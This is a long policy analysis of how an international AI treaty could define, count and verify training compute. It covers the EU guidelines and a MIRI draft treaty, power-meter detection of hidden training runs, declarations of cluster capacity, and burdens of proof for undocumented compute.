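The European Commission illustrates the wider definition with a developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 samples counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten.

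The two definitions can give very different totals. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Generating a token only requires running the model forwards, so it takes about two. If all the samples in the Commission's example are the same length, the developer uses 100 × 2 = 200 units of computation to generate them and 10 × 6 = 60 to train on the ten it keeps. The total is 260 units under the wider definition, more than four times the 60 under the narrower one.

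The guidelines also list work that developers may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- safety tests and other evaluations;
- experiments that only taught the researchers something, or that failed;
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new model learned;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers.

Suppose a developer uses the example cluster for 90 days to produce one model, and a treaty applies the Commission's wider definition with a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

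| Work | Days | FLOP | Counts towards the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | 20 | 3.5×10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training | 40 | 6.9×10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 1.7×10^25 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 15 | 2.6×10^25 | No |
| Safety tests | 5 | 0.9×10^25 | No |

The first three rows add up to 1.2×10^26 FLOP, so the developer must declare. If it publishes the synthetic data, the first row no longer counts and the total falls to 8.6×10^25, below the limit. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. The exemption is reasonable for a company that downloads such data, but a treaty should not extend it to the company that generated the data.

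Excluding parent models from the total also leaves a gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model benefits from computation that its own total does not include. The gap is limited to larger models that are older than the treaty or that come from someone else, because a developer that trained its own larger model after the treaty took effect would already have had to declare that run. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computation cost more than $5 million.

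Drafters also need a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. In the EU, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute counts as the provider of a new model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, the example cluster could modify it for 19 days before reaching that threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the same work would exceed the post-training ceiling on the first day.

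#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference on a real cluster. Generating the model's trial answers is inference, and it can take up much of the computation. This step needs little communication between groups of chips, so a verifier who identifies training by its heavy network traffic could mistake much of the process for an ordinary chatbot service.

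The Commission's reasoning about discarded samples suggests that the trial answers count as training compute. The MIRI draft reaches a similar result by including reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run. An honest developer could use either definition to work out what to add up, but a verifier would still need the developer's records to find out whether a group of chips was generating answers for users or for training.

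Erben and colleagues see this as part of a wider problem. Most training compute used to go into a distinct pre-training phase, and the size of that phase was a fair guide to what the model could do. It has become a weaker guide as developers rely more on synthetic data, models that learn from their own output, and models that do extra computation while answering. They recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to a deployed model's weights unless a rule specifically excludes it. They acknowledge that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

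#### Precision, error and the kind of model

Both texts prevent developers from choosing the numerical precision that gives the lowest total. The Commission counts every operation equally. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent in 16-bit operations.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is within 30% of it. A developer that had used 10^26 FLOP could therefore report 7.7×10^25 and stay within the margin. On the example cluster, that would mean reporting 45 days of a 58-day run. An agreement with a strict limit would need a smaller margin or a lower reporting threshold.

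Developers can calculate a training run's total compute from their hardware, or from the model as six operations × weights × tokens. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two results to check declared runs. For example, a model with 500 billion weights that trained on 33 trillion tokens would need about 10^26 FLOP by the second method. If the cluster's logs showed 1.5×10^26, the verifier could ask what the other 5×10^25 was for. The comparison cannot reveal undeclared runs, so for those Erben and colleagues suggest relying on whistleblowers and the monitoring of large clusters.

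The guidelines also define the activity by the kind of model. They normally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. One of their examples of a model that is not general-purpose is a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The weather service with 2,000 H100s could train such a model without taking on any of these EU duties. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to report the run and wait for inspectors to approve it, unless the technical body had made an exception for weather models.

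### Computation that never goes into a final run

A laboratory uses compute for much more than training the models it releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. The estimate rests partly on press reports and covers one company in one year, so other laboratories may divide their compute differently.

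If the pattern is common, a trigger based on final training runs misses most of a laboratory's research. A developer could use the example cluster for twenty experiments of 5×10^24 FLOP each. Together they would take 58 days and use 10^26 FLOP, but none would come near a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, they also would not count toward the next model's total if they produced only knowledge.

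An experiment that finds a more efficient training method lets the developer build a better model under the same limit. Drafters could respond by counting a laboratory's total training compute over a year. But this would make the rule less precise, because it would also cover companies that train many small, harmless models.

### When inference does the research

Most use-based rules do not cover inference, on the assumption that running a finished model creates nothing new. That assumption is becoming less reliable because AI systems now do part of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes these systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies.

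The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. In one experiment by Anthropic, AI models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, and the Institute notes that independent tests by Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration in AI progress by then.

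The AI agents in such an experiment write code, run tests and choose what to try next, all by inference. Some of the tests may train small models, but the agents' own weights need not change, so a definition of training based on changes to weights does not cover their work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the scale of this work could grow quickly. It predicts that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

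Scher and colleagues accept that this would undermine their draft. They write that once models can do much of the work of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

The Institute for Progress proposes a rule aimed at automated AI research. Its report responds to a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI development. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. The Institute does not say where the thresholds should be and is not certain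 they will be needed.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, opposes a legal duty to publish most technical information, but recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries would help officials judge a company's precautions, but would not show how many chips it uses for research.

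A verifier would struggle to confirm that a company had reassigned its chips as the Institute suggests. If a laboratory took 10,000 chips away from automated researchers and used them for a public chatbot, the chips would be running a finished model both before and after the change, and their power use and network traffic might look much the same. The verifier would need records of who sent the requests and what they asked for, and both users and laboratories would have good reasons to keep those private.

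### The case for use-based rules

The main argument for a use-based rule is that it applies to the act the agreement is meant to prevent. Chips are dangerous only because of what someone might do with them, such as carry out a large training run that can produce a new, more capable model.

The rule also exempts most operators. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes about 28 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, which costs $56 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Few companies spend that much on one model. Erben and colleagues recommend setting thresholds to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A hospital with a large cluster would not have to declare it unless the hospital began training on that scale.

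A limit in FLOP also doesn't need to be renegotiated when hardware improves. If a new chip were twice as fast as an H100, 10,000 of them could do the 58-day run in the same time, and the developer would declare the same 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms would still weaken the limit, as they weaken a limit on cluster size.

Erben and colleagues add the practical advantage that a developer can estimate the size of a run before it begins, whereas nobody can reliably test a model's abilities before it exists. The developer can therefore declare the run early enough for the verifier to act. If the operator of the example cluster declares a run of 10^26 FLOP in advance, the verifier has about 58 days to check progress, and about half the work should be done by day 29.

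The advantage depends on the operator declaring. If the operator switches the cluster from running a chatbot to an undeclared training run, the verifier still has 58 days to notice, but without a list of clusters it may not know which building to watch.

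## False or changed claims about what a cluster is for

A *purpose claim* is an operator's statement that a cluster serves a permitted use, such as inference or weather modelling. Often such a statement is the only evidence that a cluster runs a chatbot. Under a use-based rule, a false claim that nobody checks keeps the cluster undeclared. This loophole is the main argument for declaring clusters by capability.

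### How a purpose claim goes wrong

Some claims are false from the start. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study hardware that would let developers prove what their AI chips have done. In their example, a developer with its own data centre says it uses 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training, but the whole site is working on one large training run.

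Under that claim, the example cluster would use 4,000 H100-equivalents for training. In 90 days they would perform about 3.1×10^25 FLOP, well below the illustrative limit of 10^26, which the whole cluster would exceed. Petrie and Aarne think a cloud provider might detect this lie by monitoring how the customer's chips are connected. That check wouldn't apply to a developer that owns its data centre, because it has no cloud provider.

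Other claims are true when the operator makes them and become false later. Suppose an operator states in January that its cluster runs a chatbot. In March most of the users leave for a competitor, and the company uses the idle chips to train a new model. The staff who filed the statement may not know about the change.

A claim can also be true of only part of a cluster. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre in which users' requests and training jobs share one pool of chips. The requests have priority, and the training jobs use the remaining chips. The operator could truthfully say that such a pool serves a chatbot. If the chatbot needed 60% of the example cluster on average, the other 8,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. In practice, a single large training run would take longer because it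 would keep losing chips to other work.

One inspection on the right day can expose a claim that was false from the start. A claim that may stop being true needs repeated checks, and a claim that may be true of only part of a cluster needs a check that covers every chip. Only the first involves an intention to deceive, so an agreement with a single penalty for all three kinds of error would punish careless operators as harshly as dishonest ones.

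### The argument for ignoring purpose

The case for leaving purpose out of declarations has four steps:

1. Outsiders cannot cheaply check a purpose claim.
2. A cluster can change its purpose faster than operators update their declarations.
3. Inspectors can check installed capacity.
4. Declarations should therefore cover capacity, whatever the clusters are doing.

#### Can outsiders check a purpose claim?

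Every large cluster needs a great deal of electricity, but the amount is weak evidence of what the cluster is for. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the problems that data centres cause for power networks, describes the power needs of training and inference as comparable, so a busy chatbot and a training run could have much the same monthly electricity bill. They differ in how the load changes over time. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies unpredictably.

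A faster power meter gives much better evidence. During training, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated five-minute power readings from data centres that had declared inference. The software detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and raised a false alarm on 1% of the readings from genuine inference.

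At those rates, an honest chatbot cluster would set off about three false alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, while an unconcealed training run would set off about 276 alarms, so a verifier could hardly confuse them. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and a technician could clamp it around a cable where power enters the building. If these results hold at real sites, a verifier could check the purpose claims of a careless or overconfident operator at low cost.

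Kimpson and colleagues' simulation results may not hold in a real data centre, because they had no measurements from one and chose the strength of the inference signal themselves. Their software detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. They also simulated sites where one workload had 90% of the peak power, so it is unclear how well a meter could check a claimed 80/20 split.

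The 96% figure also applies only to operators who do not try to hide their workloads. Scher and Thiergart expect that a cheating state's workloads would be difficult to identify from outside measurements such as power. They think identification could become feasible if the inspected party gave the verifier temporary access to its code.

The meter must be outside the operator's control and at a site the verifier knows about, but a use-based rule leaves chatbot clusters off the list. Better meters therefore weaken the claim that outsiders cannot check a cluster's purpose, but they also give the verifier more reason to want a list of clusters.

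Better hardware might eventually make it possible to check what a cluster is used for. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate processor that would monitor each AI chip's work, inside a case that shows any tampering. They estimate that chips with this processor built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker starts work on them. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster but might be easier for an attacker to undo.

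#### Conversion time and the reporting cycle

A cluster's conversion time is the limit in FLOP divided by the FLOP/s that the cluster achieves. The example cluster, switched wholly to training, reaches 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's main threshold, in 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days. With 16-bit numbers it would need about 12 days. The MIRI draft and the 2024 US proposal have a reporting cycle of about 90 days. An operator that switched just after a report could finish the 6-day run and return the cluster to its chatbot about 84 days before the next report was due.

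The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Complete runs that fit in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 89 days | 1 |
| 5,000 | 23 days | 3 |
| 20,000 | 6 days | 15 |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 77 |

A 90-day cycle is thus too slow for any cluster much above 1,300 H100-equivalents, because a complete run fits between two reports.

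Drafters don't have to use a 90-day cycle and could instead require notice before any change of purpose, as the MIRI draft does for large training runs. A real switch also takes longer than these figures suggest, because engineers have to set up the new job, and some inference clusters may lack the fast links that a large run needs. Customers would also notice if a chatbot disappeared.

These points help less than they seem to. Two weeks of preparation would bring the example cluster's total to about 20 days, still less than a quarter of the reporting cycle. A duty to give notice works only for operators who intend to comply. To catch the example cluster halfway through its run, a verifier would need a new report it could trust every three days.

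Installed capacity changes much more slowly than a cluster's purpose. Buying, delivering and installing 20,000 chips usually takes months, so a register that is 90 days old is still roughly right. This is a good reason to declare capacity periodically and check purpose in some other way.

A declared cluster can be converted as quickly as an undeclared one. Scher and colleagues discuss this objection to their own plan under the name "breakout time." A country that decided to break the agreement could use its existing chips and might move too quickly for others to stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues' plan would keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI models, and it relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

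Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times longer. On the example cluster, a run that takes 6 days would then take about 580, or more than six reporting cycles. A declaration cannot slow a run that much without inspections or technical controls.

#### Can inspectors check installed capacity?

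Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look for a random sample of the declared chips, so they don't have to count every chip on site. Suppose the example cluster's operator has declared 20,000 chips and moved 200 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 300 of the declared chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator had moved 2,000, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include a missing chip.

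Undeclared chips are hard to find. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, no one has tracked them centrally. A search would have to cover the world's tens of thousands of data centres, of which probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. New chips are easier to track because the most advanced ones come from fewer than 20 factories.

Even a verifier that finds nearly all of a country's chips may miss too many. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If a country had 2 million H100-equivalents and the verifier found 99% of them, the remaining 20,000 would be enough for another cluster the size of the example. Scher and colleagues also expect that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, so declarations that nobody tested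 against independent evidence would reassure neither.

A hidden cluster defeats a use-based rule as well as a capability-based one, so inspectors can still check capacity more easily than purpose. That does not mean they could account for all the capacity in a large country, especially with a threshold as low as the 16 H100s in the MIRI draft.

### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a more general explanation of why some technologies are harder to limit than others. They compare technologies with both military and civilian uses on two variables.

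*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need closer access to find violations. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. When integration is high, the same access exposes more unrelated military and commercial secrets. Limits are therefore hardest to agree on when distinguishability is low and integration is high.

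A War on the Rocks article applies these ideas to AI by comparing compute with missile silos and fermenters, the tanks in which manufacturers grow microbes. A silo is large and fixed in place, so another state can observe it without sending inspectors, and it has no ordinary commercial use. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. According to the article, frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases".

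| | Distinguishability | Integration in civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | High | Low |
| AI cluster | Fairly high for the presence of a large cluster, low for what it computes | High |
| Fermenter | Low | High |

AI clusters resemble fermenters in how closely their civilian and military uses are integrated. The same hardware may run chatbots, weather models, commercial research and military programmes, sometimes in one building. Distinguishability depends on what the inspector is trying to establish. A large cluster's power use and chip purchases leave evidence, but it is harder to tell whether the cluster is training models or answering users, as it is to tell what a fermenter is being used for. Conversion is also quick, because the example cluster could switch between permitted and restricted work without anyone moving a machine.

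Under a capability-based declaration, inspectors need to establish only that a cluster exists and how large it is, which makes their task more like counting missile silos. This approach does not reduce integration, and it brings more civilian sites under inspection, which risks disclosing more sensitive information. Power meters might make training easier to distinguish from inference without giving the verifier access to the code, if they worked as well at real sites as in simulation.

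### What a capacity declaration leaves open

Even if the first three steps of the argument were true, they would not show that declaring capacity is enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the search for undeclared large-scale computing into two tasks, establishing that declared clusters have no undeclared uses and establishing that no undeclared clusters exist. A complete capacity declaration would accomplish only the second task.

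Suppose a country declares 50 clusters identical to the example, and inspectors visit all of them and find every chip. The inspectors now know that the country could carry out 50 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once, finishing in about 6 days, but not whether it is carrying out any. If one of the clusters were training in breach of the agreement, the declaration would still be correct and complete. A critic could fairly object that the rule has burdened 49 compliant operators without identifying the one in breach.

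The verifier still knows from the list where to look. Fifty buildings are few enough to fit with meters and inspect without warning, and the operators can open their records for compute accounting.

The argument also doesn't fully support its fourth step. It gives good reasons to keep purpose out of the trigger, where a false claim could let an operator avoid declaring, but none to keep purpose out of the declaration itself. An operator that must declare because of its chips could also be required to state what the cluster is for, and inspectors could then test that specific statement at a known address. The developer in Petrie and Aarne's example would have to declare all 20,000 chips whether or not it told the truth about the 80%, but the verifier would still need evidence from inside the site to learn that every chip was training.

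## Who must prove what: counting undocumented compute as training

Inspectors who have found every chip at a declared site still have to learn what the chips have done, and most of the evidence is in the operator's own records. If those records are poor, or the operator has deleted them, nobody may be able to show what happened. Drafters have to decide in advance who loses in that case, and if they presume that undocumented compute was training, the operator loses.

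### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers split the duty to prove something into two parts. The *burden of producing evidence* is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the decision-maker is still unsure after considering the evidence. Suppose the verifier accuses the operator of the example cluster of secret training. An agreement could require the operator to produce its logs but leave the burden of persuasion on the verifier. The accusation would then fail if the logs were ambiguous, whereas an operator who carried both burdens would be found to have trained in secret.

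The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts in Britain and the United States usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges, as it held in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007.

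Some presumptions can be rebutted by evidence, and others cannot. Many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but drop the presumption if the person turns up alive. English law presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, and no evidence about a particular child can change that. If a treaty irrebuttably presumed that undocumented compute was training, a gap in the records would itself be a violation, and an operator that had lost its logs in a fire would have no defence.

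### If the treaty says nothing

International courts normally expect the party that alleges a fact to prove it. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina argued that a precautionary approach obliged Uruguay to prove that a riverside mill would do no harm. The International Court of Justice disagreed and left the burden on Argentina, though it expected Uruguay to supply evidence it held. If an AI treaty did not address the burden of proof, a state that alleged secret training would therefore have to prove it, even though the accused state controls the building, the chips and the logs.

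The Court has eased this burden when one side controls the evidence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, so the Court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. An accuser in an AI case could ask for the same latitude, but a gap in a logbook alone would probably not meet that standard.

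Many disputes would never reach a court. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a state with a concern notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that fails, the Executive Council takes over. The article does not specify who must prove what, or to what standard. Since the United States and China each have a veto on the Council, a finding against either country would apparently need that country's consent.

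By contrast, Article XII of the same draft by Scher and colleagues would let any member state take "protective actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, if there is "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence. The same gap in the records could thus be too little evidence for a Council finding and still, in a rival's view, enough to justify an attack.

### Compute accounting step by step

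*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the approach that later proposals build on. Inspectors would rule out a forbidden training run partly by establishing which runs did take place. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the saved copies and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each one. They would then check that the training recorded in the transcript would have led to those weights.

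A saved copy that matches no transcript is direct evidence of undeclared training, so inspectors don't have to infer it from missing records. They also need to check only a few chips. Suppose a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP used 1,286 of the example cluster's 20,000 chips for all 90 days. An inspector who read the logs of 50 randomly chosen chips would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that took part.

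Shavit's method needs chips with secure logging, and he noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, could start with existing hardware. Before consulting the operator's register, the verifier can subtract chips that could not have joined a large training run, such as those that were switched off. It can then confirm entries in the register by re-running samples in a data centre that both sides trust. As long as the unexplained compute exceeds the limit, the verifier cannot rule out a violation.

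An invented ledger for the example cluster over 90 days might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Possible: 20,000 chips for 2,160 hours | 43.2 |
| Switched off under the verifier's seal | −0.9 |
| In groups whose outside links are too slow for a large run | −8.6 |
| Workloads the verifier confirmed | −32.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 |

At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 1.7 million chip-hours amount to about 6×10^24 FLOP. The ledger therefore rules out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, but not one of 10^24 FLOP.

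The lower limit also casts doubt on the third row. A group of 128 H100s with slow outside links can still train a model by itself, and in 90 days it would do almost exactly 10^24 FLOP. A verifier enforcing that limit could not exclude such groups. Training runs spread over several sites would make exclusions even harder.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the operator as a "prover" that tries to convince the verifier that no undeclared workloads ran. The verifier would record a fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data) of all data entering and leaving the site. The operator would later have to show that its declared workloads match the fingerprints. This puts the burden of producing evidence on the operator. It doesn't settle who bears the burden of persuasion, so a treaty must still say what happens if the match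 is imperfect.

### How much can stay unexplained

The share of a cluster's compute that can stay unexplained without leaving room for a violation is:

allowed share = limit in FLOP ÷ possible compute in FLOP

The example cluster can do about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow about 0.6% of its compute to go unexplained, a limit of 10^25 about 6.4%, and a limit of 10^26 about 64%. The 10^26 limit is easy to enforce at one site, because an operator that documented only half of its work would still pass.

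These shares shrink if a cheat can combine undocumented compute from several sites or periods. A developer can pause a training run, save the weights and continue elsewhere or later. If the operator of the example cluster hid 3% of its compute each quarter, it would stay within the 6.4% allowance every time, but the hidden total would pass 10^25 FLOP in the third quarter. Ten operators who each hid 6.4% at a similar site would together hide 10^26 FLOP, though this matters only if one party could use all of it.

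| Limit on a run | One example cluster, 90 days | The same cluster, one year | Ten such clusters, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 64% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.64% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.64% | 0.16% | 0.064% |

The allowance must therefore be a set amount of FLOP across everything one party controls, counted as a running total over a long period. A flat percentage would favour the largest operators, because even 1% of a large country's compute could hide several forbidden runs.

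A cheat could also combine unexplained compute at declared sites with compute at hidden ones. To allow for this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adding a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each part of the search. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, all declared sites together could then leave at most 5×10^24 FLOP unexplained, and the search for hidden clusters would have to rule out the same amount. The example cluster's allowance would fall to 3.2%.

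The assumed utilisation matters just as much. If a hidden run used the chips at 80% of peak, it would need only 4% of the cluster's chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who wanted a guarantee would have to assume 100%, which also lowers the allowance to 3.2%.

#### Whether measurements are precise enough

Measurements from outside the chips are much less exact than these allowances require, unless the operator cooperates. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest hidden computation that a record of a machine's power draw cannot rule out. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, they put it at 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, so power readings alone would rule out almost nothing. The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included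 letting the verifier re-run the declared work under the conditions it had observed.

On the example cluster, 5.9% of the 1.6×10^26 FLOP it achieves in 90 days is about 9×10^24 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^25. If "capacity" means the peak rate, the hidden amount doubles and exceeds that limit. Either way, it is at least nine times a limit of 10^24.

Recognising unfamiliar work may be easier than adding up operations. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current to a chip for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference. He then taught software to recognise the permitted activities, using no recordings of training. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways.

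This method also relies on the operator to declare the work that goes into the baseline. If an operator secretly trains a model during the baseline recording, the software learns to treat training as normal and raises no alarm when hidden training happens later. An agreement that used this method would have to let the verifier supervise the recording.

### A strong rule and a weak rule

"Counting undocumented compute as training" can mean either of two rules. The strong rule treats all unexplained compute as training and adds it to the operator's total. The weak rule requires only that unexplained compute stay below the limit, whatever the chips were doing.

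Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and the operator of the example cluster has declared a permitted training run of 7×10^24. A further 3% of the cluster's compute, about 4.7×10^24 FLOP, is unexplained. The operator has broken the agreement under the strong rule, because the total is 1.17×10^25, but not under the weak rule, because neither figure alone reaches the limit.

The weak rule has a loophole, since the operator could have used the unexplained 4.7×10^24 FLOP to continue training the declared model. Drafters can close it without adopting the strong rule by requiring the largest declared run plus the unexplained compute to stay below the limit. This operator would fail that test too, but one that had declared no training could leave almost 10^25 FLOP undocumented.

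The strong rule becomes very harsh when an agreement's reporting threshold is low. The MIRI draft requires advance reports of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, an amount the example cluster passes in about eight minutes. Scher and colleagues do not propose the strong rule, but if an agreement combined it with their threshold, eight undocumented minutes in 90 days would count as an unreported training run, and no operator could keep records complete enough to avoid that.

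The weak rule also needs no presumption about the past, because drafters can write it as an ordinary duty to document all but a stated amount of compute. An operator that documents too little breaks that duty, and the verifier doesn't have to accuse it of building a forbidden model. Under the strong rule, the verifier makes that accusation whenever an operator documents too little, so the rule must include a right of rebuttal.

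### Presumptions in existing texts

The best-known presumption based on training compute is in the EU AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on additional duties, including safety testing and incident reporting.

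Article 52 allows a developer to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", it rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The developer therefore carries both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, and the developer can then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

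Under the EU presumption, the amount of compute is documented, and the dispute is about what the model can do, which the developer can test. A presumption about undocumented compute applies when documents are missing, and those documents would be the most natural rebuttal. Copying the EU procedure into a treaty would therefore give operators a right of rebuttal that many could not use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases a presumption on a party's refusal to cooperate with verification. Others could treat the refusal as a sign of a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. This presumption seems easier to defend than one based on gaps in documentation, because a party can avoid it by cooperating. Shavit assumes that a cheat will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and such a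 cheat would answer inspectors' questions. The presumption complements this assumption by covering parties that refuse.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has several default rules in different articles. Under Article V, broken and surplus chips count as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Without that rule, an operator could write off 1,286 chips as defective and use them for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Honest operators can comply fairly easily because they still have the broken chips and can hand them over.

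Under Article VII, if the technical body judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance that hardware is not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off. The technical body does not have to find a violation or even a gap in the records, so an operator with careful records can still lose the use of its hardware because verification technology is weak.

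The draft also says that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, and it provides no way to rebut this. An accuser still has to show that the run took place, but a developer could not excuse it by proving that the model was for weather forecasts. The developer would have to make that argument beforehand, in a request for an exception. Article VI uses presumptions to guide licensing decisions on AI chip sales, favouring approval for sales between members and denial for sales to outsiders.

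| Rule | Fact that triggers it | Consequence | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | Model counts as high-impact | Substantiated arguments to the Commission |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Refusal to cooperate | Others may treat it as a sign of violation | Cooperating |
| MIRI draft, Article II | Unauthorised development above the limits | Counts as an attempt at superintelligence | Authorisation beforehand |
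| MIRI draft, Article V | Chip reported as broken | Counts as working | Certified destruction |
| MIRI draft, Article VII | Verifier cannot get enough assurance | Owner switches chips off | Better verification |

### Why honest operators can have gaps

An honest operator may fail to account for some of its compute because a careful verifier makes assumptions that favour suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to compare declared work with available compute, and all three can leave an honest operator with unexplained compute.

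The verifier can count the chip-hours in use and credit each declared workload with the hours an efficient operator would have needed. Real utilisation ranges from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the example cluster runs a permitted workload of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which takes 34.7 million chip-hours. A verifier who assumes 50% utilisation credits the workload with 27.8 million. The other 6.9 million chip-hours would appear to be 2.5×10^25 FLOP of hidden work, two and a half times a limit of 10^25, even though the operator did no hidden work.

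Another way is to estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power use and compare it with the number the declared model needed. During training, chips often recompute results because that is faster than storing them, so they do more operations than the model strictly requires. If the example cluster trained for the whole 90 days and recomputation added 20% to its operations, a strict count would leave one-sixth of the total, about 2.6×10^25 FLOP, unaccounted for.

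A verifier can also compare each workload's physical signature, such as its power pattern, with the one expected for the declared work. The difficulty is then predicting that expected signature. The verifier could measure it by running the same work on its own hardware, but that is safe only if nobody has tampered with the design of the chips.

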